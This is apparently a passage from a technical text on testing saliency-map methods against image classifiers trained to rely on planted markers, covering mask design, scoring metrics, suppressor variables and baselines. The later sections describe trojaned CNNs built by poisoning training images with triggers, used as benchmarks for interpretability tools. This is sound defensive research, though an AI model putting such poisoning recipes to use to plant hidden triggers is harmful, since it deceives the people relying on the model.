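An attribution method explains one output class at a time. When a cheating network classifies a marked cat as an automobile, the square is evidence for "automobile" and against "cat". Grad-CAM keeps only the evidence for the chosen class, so it should highlight the square on a map for "automobile" and leave it dark on a map for "cat". The input-gradient map, however, is identical for both classes. Birchfield's network has a single score, with automobiles at one end and cats at the other, so switching the class only reverses the sign of every derivative, and the map discards the sign.

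Experimenters usually explain the class that the network predicts. For a marked image, this is the marker's class whenever the cheat works. If the network still predicts "cat", the experimenter ends up explaining that class instead, without having decided to. Explaining the marker's class for every image avoids this, but it's still unclear how bright the marker should be on the map when the network predicts another class. The simplest solution is to test only images whose predicted class changes when the experimenter adds the marker.

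### When an empty spot is evidence

If every automobile in training had the square in the top-left corner, an empty corner is conclusive evidence of a cat, and a map that highlights that corner may be correct. The evidence weakens as the marker becomes rarer. If only one automobile in ten had the square, the formula for partial marking gives an unmarked image about a 47% chance of being an automobile, so checking for an empty corner would give a network almost no help in classifying the image.

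Zhou and colleagues built their mask around this possibility. They imagine a dataset in which images of the positive class have a watermark at the top and images of the negative class have one at the bottom. A network could give the negative answer because the top edge is empty. If the mask covered only the watermark that is present, it would condemn a map for highlighting exactly what the network used. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier tests often made this mistake, including the one that paired dogs and birds with backgrounds. Their own mask is the union of all the regions that any of the planted changes could affect:

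$$\phi_{\cup}(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

Here the mask $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ that change when the experimenter applies manipulation $l$. The mask is the same whether or not the image is marked. In the watermark example, it includes both edges in every image.

The union mask also has to contain everything that reveals the marker indirectly. If the experimenter pastes a dog onto a new background and treats that background as the marker, the marker has a dog-shaped hole in it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a map tracing the hole's outline might mean the network recognised the dog by its shape.

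A marker that moves makes the mask larger. Zhou and colleagues' mask for a watermark covered the whole rectangle in which it could appear, most of which was empty in any one image. If the marker can appear anywhere, the mask covers the whole image and every map scores 100%. For marked images, the experimenter can go back to using only the pixels that the marker covers. Unmarked images have no particular spot that a map should highlight, because the network has to check everywhere to establish that the marker is absent.

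A fixed marker makes the empty spot in unmarked images informative, but the network doesn't have to use it. Birchfield's network discards the positions of its filters' responses, so unless the filters can detect the border of the image, it can't distinguish an empty corner from an empty patch anywhere else. It may output "cat" by default when it detects no square. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their networks did something similar, because maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. When the marker is fixed, a map of an unmarked image should therefore be allowed, but not required, to highlight the empty spot.

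Many tests leave unmarked images out of the scoring. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, trained networks to tell images with two small artificial lesions from images without any. The lesions could be anywhere in the top half of the brain area. The researchers scored the maps only on 200 images with lesions, because their measures need both lesion pixels and background pixels. They could only inspect the maps for lesion-free images by eye, and three of the eight methods marked lesions that weren't there, mostly when the background was a brain scan. Such a map would mislead a doctor, but it may still be faithful to the network. The input gradient, one of the three methods, can be large wherever a slight change would make healthy tissue look more like a lesion.

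### Five artefacts on photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues used the union mask to test five attribution methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other features. They collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species from Flickr and trained networks, with coin-flip labels, on pairs of easily confused species. They planted one of five artefacts: a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random noise, or a watermark made of the letters "IMG" and four digits.

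The analysed networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all of each map's total value should have fallen inside the mask. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% inside the mask. The masks covered 40% of the image on average, so a map with the same value everywhere would have averaged 40%. The results also depended heavily on the artefact, so a good score with watermarks would not have justified using SHAP to look for blur.

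Zhou and colleagues also computed maps at several points during training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must rely more on the artefact, so the share of attribution inside the mask should rise too. This trend was clearest for SHAP with the watermark, and slight or erratic for the other combinations of method and artefact.

These 2021 results now seem to overstate how well the methods work. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the maps with those of networks that don't cheat, and Clark and colleagues later found that watermarks receive about twice the average importance even in networks trained without them. Some of the 69% may therefore be unrelated to the cheat.

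### When the network uses both marker and object

A correct map is harder to define when the network also uses the object. Suppose a network answers "automobile" if it detects either the square or wheels. On a marked automobile, covering only one of them doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues use a case like this to criticise tests that remove one feature at a time, because the first feature removed appears useless. An experimenter could accept a map that highlights the square, the wheels or both, but then a map that highlights only the wheels passes even though it doesn't reveal the cheat. If the mask contains only the square, a map that correctly includes the wheels scores lower.

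Zhou and colleagues tried to calculate how much of the map the marker should get. They divided the image into the marker region $M$ and everything else, $O$, and applied the Shapley value to accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy achieved with the information in brackets. The marker's credit is its average contribution when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$v_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M,O) - a(O)\,\big]$$

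Suppose a network predicts the labels perfectly, and the labels match the true species 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with everything but the marker, and 1 with the marker, whether or not the rest of the image is available. Adding the marker therefore raises accuracy by 0.5 when nothing else is available and by at least 0.2 when the rest of the image is. The marker's credit is the average of these two gains, which is at least ½(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35, or 70% of the 0.5 to be shared. In general, if a share $r$ of the labels are true, the marker should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the map.

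They trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. For the watermark, SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The input gradient also stayed close to the predicted range, but only on images that contained the watermark. The other artefacts showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

This is weaker evidence against the methods than the coin-flip experiment. When every label is true, the formula requires at least half the map's credit to go to the marker, even if the network recognises the birds and does not use the marker. The correct map for that network would give the marker no credit. The formula measures how useful the marker is for predicting the label, which can differ from how much the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether this way of calculating credit is reasonable. It is safer to test with coin-flip labels, or with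 images on which adding the marker changes the network's prediction, because the correct answer is then clear.

### The bat, the hitter and the glove

In the tests so far, the network's decision depends on one planted feature, perhaps together with the object. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) asked what happens when it depends on several. Their example is a network trained to recognise baseball bats, which might infer the bat from a hitter and a glove. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, not the bat as one would expect.

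To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the three objects with simple shapes. The letter A or B stands for the bat, a 4×4-pixel box for the hitter and a 10×10-pixel box for the glove. The shapes are white and appear at random positions on a black 64×64-pixel image. There are twelve possible combinations, since the letter can be A, B or missing and each box can be present or absent. They labelled the images by a rule, trained a network on them, and checked its accuracy on each combination separately, which confirms that the network's answers follow the rule. They did this for seven rules. Two depend on one object, for example "answer 1 if the large box is present", and five depend on combinations, for example "answer 1 if both boxes are present".

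A map succeeded if more than half of its total fell on the objects that decided the answer. With the two rules that depend on one object, most methods succeeded on average, but the input gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related deconvolution method did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline image, succeeded for every combination of objects under both rules. With the five more complicated rules, only one variant of LRP succeeded for every combination, and only on the rule about both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted practically every object in the image under every rule, so a user couldn't tell from the maps which rule the network followed.

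Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method now scored far below the 50% threshold on the combination of objects where it did worst, even with the simple rules. They conclude that the scores on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit on what to expect in practice.

Some of the successes on black backgrounds were also easy to achieve. If an image contains only the two boxes, both solid white, a plain copy of the image has 86% of its brightness in the large one. The copy would pass under the large-box rule without containing any information about the network. The results of Clark and colleagues show that this is a practical concern.

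Some of the failures are also open to dispute. Under one of the complicated rules, the answer is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 if only the large one is. If the large box is missing, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B. For an image with only the large box and the letter B, the answer is 0 and changing the letter makes no difference, so Kim and colleagues expected the map to highlight only the box. Every method put less than half of its total highlighting on the box, and most put more on the letter.

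A defender of Shapley values could reply that the letter deserves credit. Suppose the network outputs 0 for an empty image, a case the rule doesn't cover. Adding the B to an empty image changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding it when the box is already there changes nothing, so its average effect is +½. Adding the box to an empty image changes nothing, and adding it to the B changes the output from 1 to 0, so its average effect is −½. The two objects get equal credit, and an exact Shapley map would narrowly fail the test. The absence of the small box matters too, since adding it would change the output from 0 to 1, but no mask can show this because the box could have been anywhere. The correct map depends on what "important" means, even when everyone agrees on what the network computes.

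### Is it an error to highlight a feature that says nothing about the class?

Zhou and colleagues expected features that carry no information about the label to fade from the map, on the grounds that relying on them can only reduce accuracy. There is a simple counterexample. Let the class $y$ be 1 for automobiles and −1 for cats, equally common, and suppose the network receives two numbers:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

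The disturbance $d$ is independent of $y$. The second number therefore says nothing about the class, and anyone who guessed from it alone would be right half the time. The first number contains the class, but the disturbance obscures it. If $x_1$ is 4, the image could be an automobile with a disturbance of 3 or a cat with a disturbance of 5. Subtracting one number from the other settles the matter:

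$$x_1 - x_2 = y$$

This rule is always right, and it gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of $x_1$ but opposite in sign. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor. The table shows the importance of the two numbers under several measures if $d$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 2.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the rule, which is also the gradient | 1 | −1 |
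| Increase in mean squared error when the weight is set to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the best guess from this number alone | 69% | 50% |
| Covariance with the rule's output | 1 | 0 |

By the first two measures, $x_2$ matters about as much as $x_1$. By the last two, it doesn't matter at all.

One answer is that highlighting $x_2$ is correct, because importance means influence on the network's output. If $x_2$ rises by 1, the output falls by 1, and a network without $x_2$ makes many more mistakes. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ determines the class. A map that left out $x_2$ would mislead someone who wants to know what the network computes.

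The other answer is that highlighting $x_2$ is an error, because importance requires a statistical association with the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) tentatively defines importance this way. It analyses a more general version of the example, in which the disturbances in the two numbers are correlated but not identical. Whenever there is any correlation, the best possible rule still gives $x_2$ a nonzero weight, so the gradient highlights it. Tests that remove or shuffle features also credit $x_2$, so researchers who validate maps with them will reward methods for highlighting suppressors. A method called Pattern, which uses the covariance in the last row of the table, gives $x_2$ exactly zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that credit suppressors "suppressor attributors"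 and counts gradient methods and LRP among them.

The argument for this definition is based on how people use the maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that users often assume a highlighted feature is related to the thing being predicted, and that this mistake could have severe consequences in high-stakes fields. A doctor who saw $x_2$ highlighted might look for a nonexistent link between it and the disease.

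But the definition excludes too much if we apply it to each feature separately, which is roughly how *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the proposed remedies. Suppose an image is an automobile if exactly one of two corners contains a white square, and each corner has a square half the time, independently of the other. The two corners together determine the class, but neither alone helps predict it, so neither would count as important. Yet a network that used both would clearly be cheating.

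Influence is the better definition for describing what a network computes. But a person looking for a cheat wants to know only whether the network uses the marker as a sign of the class. A suppressor has influence without being a sign of the class, and a map that shows only importance doesn't distinguish suppressors from signs.

This complicates the control. Suppose a translucent watermark brightens the pixels beneath it and appears on half the cats and half the automobiles. Its presence doesn't help predict the class, but where it covers an animal's fur it changes the values that the network needs. The network can learn to detect the watermark where it lies over plain background and subtract its effect from the fur. Such a network uses the watermark but doesn't cheat, and its spurious score should be close to zero because the subtraction works. A map that highlights the watermark may be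 correct if importance means influence, but it is wrong if importance requires association with the class. Either way, a user would probably take the map as a sign of cheating, and Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could needlessly reduce its accuracy.

The experimenter can reduce this ambiguity when designing the test. A network that never saw the marker in training can't have learned to cancel it, so it makes a cleaner control than one trained with the marker on both classes. An opaque marker in an empty corner also helps, because there is nothing underneath to recover. Some ambiguity remains, since a bright square can still activate filters the network needs to recognize the object, and a network trained on such squares may learn to compensate.

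## Scoring the maps, with black and white maps as baselines

Once the mask is fixed, a program can score thousands of maps without anyone looking at them. A map that does badly on one score may be perfect on another. To find out what a score measures, it helps to apply it first to a black map, which gives every pixel zero, and a white map, which gives every pixel the maximum. Neither map contains any information, so if either does well, a good score doesn't prove that a method found the marker.

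### What each score measures

Suppose an image has $D$ pixels and the mask $M$ covers $n$ of them. Let $s_i$ be the map's value at pixel $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $m_i$ be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it.

The peak test, which Birchfield used, considers only the brightest pixel. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, describe it under its usual name, the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the mask, and a method's score is its proportion of hits:

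$$\text{peak score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The rest of the map doesn't affect the score. A map with one bright dot in the marker gets the same score as one that also has a slightly dimmer glow over the whole object.

Zhou and colleagues' score, the share of the map's total that falls inside the mask, takes every pixel into account. It is hard to interpret without the size of the mask, because a large mask captures a lot of importance by chance. Dividing the mean importance inside the mask by the mean over the whole image corrects for this:

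$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} s_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} s_i} = \text{share} \times \frac{D}{n}$$

SHAP's 69% share on the bird photographs, where the masks covered 40% of the image on average, gives a ratio of roughly 1.7. The same share on Birchfield's 25-pixel marker would give a ratio of 28.

The mean value inside the mask is misleading on its own, because some methods produce higher values than others across the whole map. Li and colleagues pasted objects onto photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They scored each method by the mean importance of the object's pixels in the first network minus their mean importance in the second. Grad-CAM ranked first of five methods, but when they divided each mean by the map's total, it ranked last on one of the two architectures they tested.

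Another group of scores first turns the map into a yes-or-no answer for each pixel. Let $H$ be the set of highlighted pixels, meaning those with a value above some threshold. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

Precision is the proportion of highlighted pixels that lie in the marker, and recall is the proportion of the marker that the map highlights. (Zhang and colleagues used the same terms for versions without a threshold.) IoU (intersection over union) is high only when both are high. The threshold can be a fixed value or a fraction of the map's own maximum. Li and colleagues used half the maximum to measure precision on ordinary photographs, with the object in place of the marker. RISE, which adds up many random masks, weighting each by how well the network does with it,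 had the lowest precision of the methods they tested. It was still among the best on the peak test because its brightest pixel was usually on the object, even though much of its highlighted area was not.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marker pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel outside the marker, with ties counting as one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n(D-n)} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \notin M} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

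The remaining scores treat the mask as a picture and ask how closely the map resembles it. The simplest is the mean absolute difference, or L1 distance, where lower is better:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i - m_i|$$

Pearson correlation measures whether the map is high where the mask is high, regardless of the map's overall brightness and contrast. Structural similarity, or SSIM, slides a small window over both pictures and compares their means $\mu$, their variances $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{sm}$ at each position:

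$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_s\mu_m + c_1)(2\sigma_{sm} + c_2)}{(\mu_s^2 + \mu_m^2 + c_1)(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_m^2 + c_2)}$$

The tiny constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ (0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1) prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all positions, and identical pictures score 1.

### Four maps of the same image

This example uses four maps of a 32×32 image with a 5×5 marker in the top-left corner, as in Birchfield's test. Two maps are constant. The third is black except for one white pixel inside the marker. The fourth gives every marker pixel 0.9 and every other pixel 0.1, so it ranks every marker pixel above all the others. The threshold for precision, recall and IoU is 0.5, and the SSIM window is 7×7 pixels.

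| Score | Black | White | One bright pixel | Marker 0.9, rest 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask | undefined | 0.024 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Ratio to the image mean | undefined | 1 | 41 | 7.5 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.024 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| IoU | 0 | 0.024 | 0.04 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | undefined | 0.20 | 1 |
| L1 distance (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.976 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
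| SSIM | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

By L1 distance, the black map is four times as good as the map that orders every pixel correctly, because the black map is wrong about only 25 pixels while the other is slightly wrong about all 1,024.

A little algebra shows what it takes to beat the black map. The black map's distance is $n/D$, and for any map with values between 0 and 1 the distance is

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{D}\Big( n - \sum_{i \in M} s_i + \sum_{i \notin M} s_i \Big)$$

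This is below $n/D$ exactly when the map's total inside the mask exceeds its total outside, that is, when the share is above one half. The map with one bright pixel passes, and the map with 0.9 and 0.1 fails. Beating the black map is therefore hard when the marker is small. On this image, the marker's pixels must have more than 20 times the average importance. Kim and colleagues set the same standard when they required more than half of a map's total to fall on the deciding objects.

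SSIM favours the black map even more. In a 32×32 image, the 7×7 window has 676 possible positions, and only 25 of them touch the marker. At the other 651, the mask and the map are both entirely black, which is a perfect match, so the black map scores 0.96 overall. At those positions, the map with 0.9 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.1 and the mask has a mean of 0, so the map scores only about 0.01 there.

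Adebayo and colleagues reported average SSIM scores of 0.47 to 0.88 for the hospital tag. If their tag covered about as small a part of the image as Birchfield's square, a black map would have scored higher than all of these averages.

Rescaling can reverse these rankings. Many programs subtract a map's minimum and divide by its new maximum before scoring or displaying it. That would turn the map with 0.9 and 0.1 into an exact copy of the mask, with an L1 distance of 0 and an SSIM of 1. Real maps have uneven noise, which rescaling can't remove. A map that was perfect on the marker but averaged more than 0.025 elsewhere would still score worse than the black map on L1.

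AUROC and correlation don't have this problem, but AUROC can be high even when the marker doesn't stand out to a viewer. Suppose a map's brightest 50 pixels are all on the car's wheels and the 25 marker pixels come next. The AUROC is still 0.95, because each marker pixel outranks 949 of the 999 pixels outside the marker, but a viewer would see a bright patch twice the size of the marker, in the wrong place. A map with 0.51 on the marker and 0.50 everywhere else gets a perfect AUROC, although without rescaling it would look uniformly grey.

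The share seems the best single choice for catching a cheat. The map with one bright pixel gets full marks, which is right if the network may be using only part of the marker, and a map that mostly highlights the car scores low. The share should be reported with the size of the mask, or as a ratio. A black map, for which the share is undefined, should count as a failure to find the marker. If a program left undefined values out of the average, a method that produced nine black maps and one good one would score as well as a method that produced ten good ones.

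### When every pixel is the brightest

The peak test also needs such a rule. Software always returns a brightest pixel, and for a constant map it returns the top-left one. A black map therefore scores a hit every time if the marker is in that corner and a miss every time if it is in the bottom-right corner.

This probably made little difference on Birchfield's marked images, because the square gives the cheating network strong evidence for "automobile" and the maps should not be black. But the result for unmarked images, where Grad-CAM's peak fell in the empty corner 92% of the time, does depend on it. If Birchfield's program explained the automobile score, an unmarked cat image may have contained no evidence for that class. Grad-CAM would then produce a black map, and the program would record a hit in the corner.

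Birchfield doesn't say how ties were handled and gives no figures for the honest network on unmarked images, which would have helped show whether the 92% is an artefact. It may be one, so it shouldn't count as evidence that Grad-CAM detects a cheat when the marker is absent. An easy check would be to count the maps whose maximum equals their minimum, or to train another network with the marker in a different corner.

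A fairer peak test divides the credit among tied pixels. If $T$ is the set of pixels that share the maximum, the map gets

$$\text{credit} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|T|}$$

An ordinary map with one brightest pixel still scores 1 or 0. A constant map scores $25/1024$, or 2.4%, the same as random guessing.

### How a map ends up black or white

A constant map may result from a fault in the method or the surrounding code, or it may be correct. Grad-CAM can produce a black map by design, because its last step sets negative values to zero. Suppose only two filters respond at some position, with values 3 and 1, and their weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 0.8. The weighted sum is −0.7, so the map shows zero there. If the sum is negative at every position, the whole map is black. When the network classifies a marked cat as an automobile, a black map for "cat" may correctly show that nothing in the picture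 counted as evidence for a cat.

A black map can also arise when the network is very sure of its answer. A network with two classes usually turns its score $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the derivative of that probability with respect to a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

At $p = 0.999$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, so every value in the map is a thousand times smaller than it would be if the program had used the score. Stored as an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, such a map could round to black. Rescaling the map before storing it would prevent this, since every pixel shrinks by the same factor. Birchfield sets this comparison as an exercise. Rescaling no longer works once $z$ exceeds about 17, because the 32-bit numbers that most networks use then round $p$ to exactly 1, which makes the factor and every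 value in the map exactly zero.

This failure is awkward for a test with a planted cheat, because a network that has learned a marker well may be almost certain of its answer whenever the marker is present. The strongest cheats would then be the most likely to give black maps. Computing the map from the score instead of the probability fixes this, but users have to know which one their program uses. The function in Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a code example for a widely used software library, differentiates whatever the network outputs for its top class, so it uses probabilities if the network's last layer outputs them.

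With more than two classes, the choice affects the map's pattern as well as its brightness. One class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores, so a pixel that raises every score equally doesn't change it.

Rescaling itself fails on a constant map. The usual formula is

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}$$

Rescaling a constant map divides zero by zero, which the computer records as "not a number". NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, treats this value as larger than any number when finding a maximum, so the reported peak is again the first pixel and a top-left marker again scores a hit. Programmers often avoid the error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, but then a white map comes out black, because its numerator is zero. If a map is almost constant, rescaling can stretch rounding errors of one part in a million to the full range from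 black to white and make them look like a pattern.

White maps are most likely with methods that learn the map by trial and error. Such a method looks for a mask $k$ that keeps as little of the image as possible while preserving the network's answer. It might minimise

$$\lambda \cdot \text{area}(k) - p(k)$$

Here $\text{area}(k)$ is the fraction of the image that the mask keeps, $p(k)$ is the network's probability for the class given only that part, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for size. Suppose a cheating network gives "automobile" a probability of 0.99 for the full image, 0.97 for the marker alone and 0.02 for a blank image. A map that keeps only the marker scores best if $\lambda$ is between about 0.02 and 39. Below that range the white map, which keeps everything, scores better, and above it the black map, which keeps nothing, does.

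That range is wide because the marker is tiny. If the marker were a blurred background covering 80% of the image, with the same three probabilities, $\lambda$ would have to be between 0.1 and 1.2. A user who had chosen $\lambda = 5$ using small markers would get a black map for the blur, even though the network relied on it just as much.

### An edge detector and a blank map

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 attribution methods with a trivial baseline. They altered the training images of a ResNet-50 classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to plant triggers in it, which made it what security researchers call a trojaned network. The triggers for the saliency map test were four pictures: a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. The network learned to label images containing the smiley face "bullfrog".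 Each picture measured 64×64 pixels in an image of 224×224 and could appear anywhere. They blurred the pictures' edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for a sharp outline. About one training image in 3,000 carried a given trigger, and after training the triggers worked on 92% to 98% of validation images. They then repeated the test on a second architecture, VGG-19.

They computed maps for 100 images with triggers and measured the correlation between each map and the mask. Their baseline was an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the network. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat it. The input gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling were somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, were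 apparently no better.

Before the paper appeared at NeurIPS, Casper had presented the experiment with a different score, L1 distance, and a blank map of zeros as a second baseline. On that score, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always lost to the blank map.

The two versions seem to contradict each other about the edge detector, probably because they use different scores. An edge detector highlights outlines all over the image, so its L1 distance is large. A map that is dark almost everywhere has a smaller distance, even if its few bright pixels are in the wrong place. Correlation ignores overall brightness, so dark maps lose that advantage. The blank map also drops out of the comparison, since a constant map has no correlation with anything.

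A map can highlight the trigger strongly and still lose to the blank map. The trigger covered only 8% of the image, so a map that gave the trigger's pixels up to six times the average importance would still have lost. The maps also contained negative values, down to −1, which made the blank map even harder to beat. Casper acknowledged that a losing map can still be informative, because a person may recognise the trigger from a map that highlights only part of it. He also pointed out that adding a single bright pixel in the right place to the blank map is enough to beat it. Both points are correct, and they show that L1 is a poor measure of whether a map would help someone find the trigger. Comparing the maps with the edge detector by correlation is more useful.

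Occlusion's success also calls for some caution. Casper and colleagues say that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, and a 64×64 trigger may happen to suit it. They describe the benchmark as one way to gain evidence about a tool's usefulness, not a sufficient measure of it. They also see an advantage in having to train only one network. This saves time, but it means they didn't compute the same maps for a network without the triggers, so a method could have done well by highlighting any small picture that looked out of place.

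### Rectangles around the trigger

Three years earlier, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) had run a larger test of this kind in *What Do You See?*, with seven attribution methods, 100 test images and 36 trojaned networks built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half the networks had learned one trigger, a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, either in the bottom-right corner or at a random position. The other half had learned eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape, each paired with its own class. Lin and colleagues computed maps only for images that the network misclassified because of the trigger.

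Lin and colleagues scored each map by running an edge detector over it and drawing the smallest rectangle that contained every edge. They compared this rectangle with the true position of the trigger by IoU. A second score, the recovering rate, tests whether the map highlights the cause of the error. They replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those from the original image, ran the network again, and measured the proportion of images for which it returned to the correct class. A third score, the recovering difference, counts the pixels that still differ from the original image after the replacement.

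The table shows averages over the 18 networks with a single trigger, calculated from Lin and colleagues' published results for each network.

| Method | Mean IoU | Mean recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Input gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 |
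| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. The recovering rates give this some support, since LIME had the best rate in 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers. But by IoU, LIME was the best method in only one of the 18 networks with a single trigger, and three other methods had higher averages.

The discrepancy arises because a rectangle can be far too large and still get a perfect recovering rate. On ResNet-50 with a 20×20 trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an IoU of only 0.16 but a recovering rate of 100%. Lin and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM's rectangle covered the whole trigger on this architecture, so with an IoU of 0.16 it must have been about six times as large as the trigger on a typical image. Some of the excess is unavoidable, because ResNet-50's last feature maps usually have 7×7 cells,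 and a single cell covers 32×32 pixels, two and a half times the area of the trigger.

A rectangle around the whole image is therefore this scoring's equivalent of the white map. It would restore the original picture completely, giving a recovering difference of zero and a recovering rate as high as the network's accuracy on unmarked images. Only its IoU would be poor, at 0.008 for a 20×20 trigger in a 224×224 image. Such a rectangle could easily arise by accident. If a map highlighted the trigger in the bottom-right corner perfectly but also had one bright dot at the top left, the rectangle would stretch across the entire image. A constant map has no edges, so it would produce no rectangle to score.

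A low recovering rate can also understate a map's accuracy. On AlexNet, Lin and colleagues found a case where the rectangle matched a small trigger almost perfectly, but the thin strip of trigger outside it was enough to keep the network's answer wrong. On VGG-16, the input gradient highlighted only the edges of large triggers. Its recovering rate for a square trigger in the corner fell from 73% to 24% as the square's side grew from 20 to 60 pixels. The network may really have been detecting edges, in which case the map correctly left the middle dark.

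Occlusion did best in the test by Casper and colleagues but was among the worst here. On the most comparable triggers, which were 60×60 and placed at random, its IoU was 0.10 on VGG-16, 0.11 on ResNet-50 and 0.23 on AlexNet. No method did worse on the first two architectures. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed steps by which the covering patch moves, since a randomly placed trigger may straddle two of them. But Casper and colleagues placed their triggers at random too. The difference may come from the size of the patch, which Lin and colleagues left at its default setting, or from the score. A blocky map that is bright over half the trigger can correlate well with the mask, but the rectangle around the bright area will have a low IoU. Until someone scores the same maps both ways, neither ranking can reliably guide the choice of method.

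### Later tests with planted triggers

Casper and colleagues argue that a saliency map can reveal a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it, and their later work moved away from maps. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest based on their benchmark. Entrants tried to set a record for rediscovering triggers with new methods, and to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any means. The paper calls planted triggers a basic sanity check for interpretability tools.

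Yang, Akhtar and colleagues keep the idea behind the recovering rate in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024). They replace pixels of the marked image with pixels of the clean one where the map indicates, but they don't draw a rectangle first, so a stray dot no longer spoils the result. They object that Lin and colleagues couldn't guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the network's answer. They also require a score to respond to differences between maps. This is a weakness of the peak test, because very different maps can share the same brightest pixel. They warn that a method's results depend on how the experimenter processes the map and which of the network's outputs it explains. A fair comparison therefore requires fixing both choices, along with the mask, in advance.

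## Comparing the cheating network with an honest one

A saliency map can match the mask closely without reflecting the cheat. Some attribution methods highlight sharp edges and extreme pixel values whatever the network has learned, and a white square in an empty corner has both. Computing the same maps on the same marked images for a network that doesn't use the marker tests for this. If that network's maps highlight the marker just as strongly, the cheating network's maps are not evidence of cheating, however closely they match the mask.

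### Four kinds of map

Two networks and two versions of each image give four kinds of map:

| | Marked image | Unmarked image |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating network | Should highlight the marker | May highlight the empty spot if the marker had a fixed position |
| Honest network | Should not highlight the marker | Shows how bright that spot is when there is nothing to find |

The honest network's maps of unmarked images may look redundant, but without them a method that always brightens the top-left corner could pass for one that has found something there. Each pattern of results has a different likely explanation:

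| Where the marker's position is bright | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cheating network, marked images | The map reflects the cheat |
| Cheating network, marked and unmarked images | The map reflects the cheat, and the network also treats the empty spot as evidence |
| Both networks, marked images | The method reacts to the marker's appearance |
| All four | The method favours that position, or its maps are white |
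| None | The method misses the cheat, or its maps are black |

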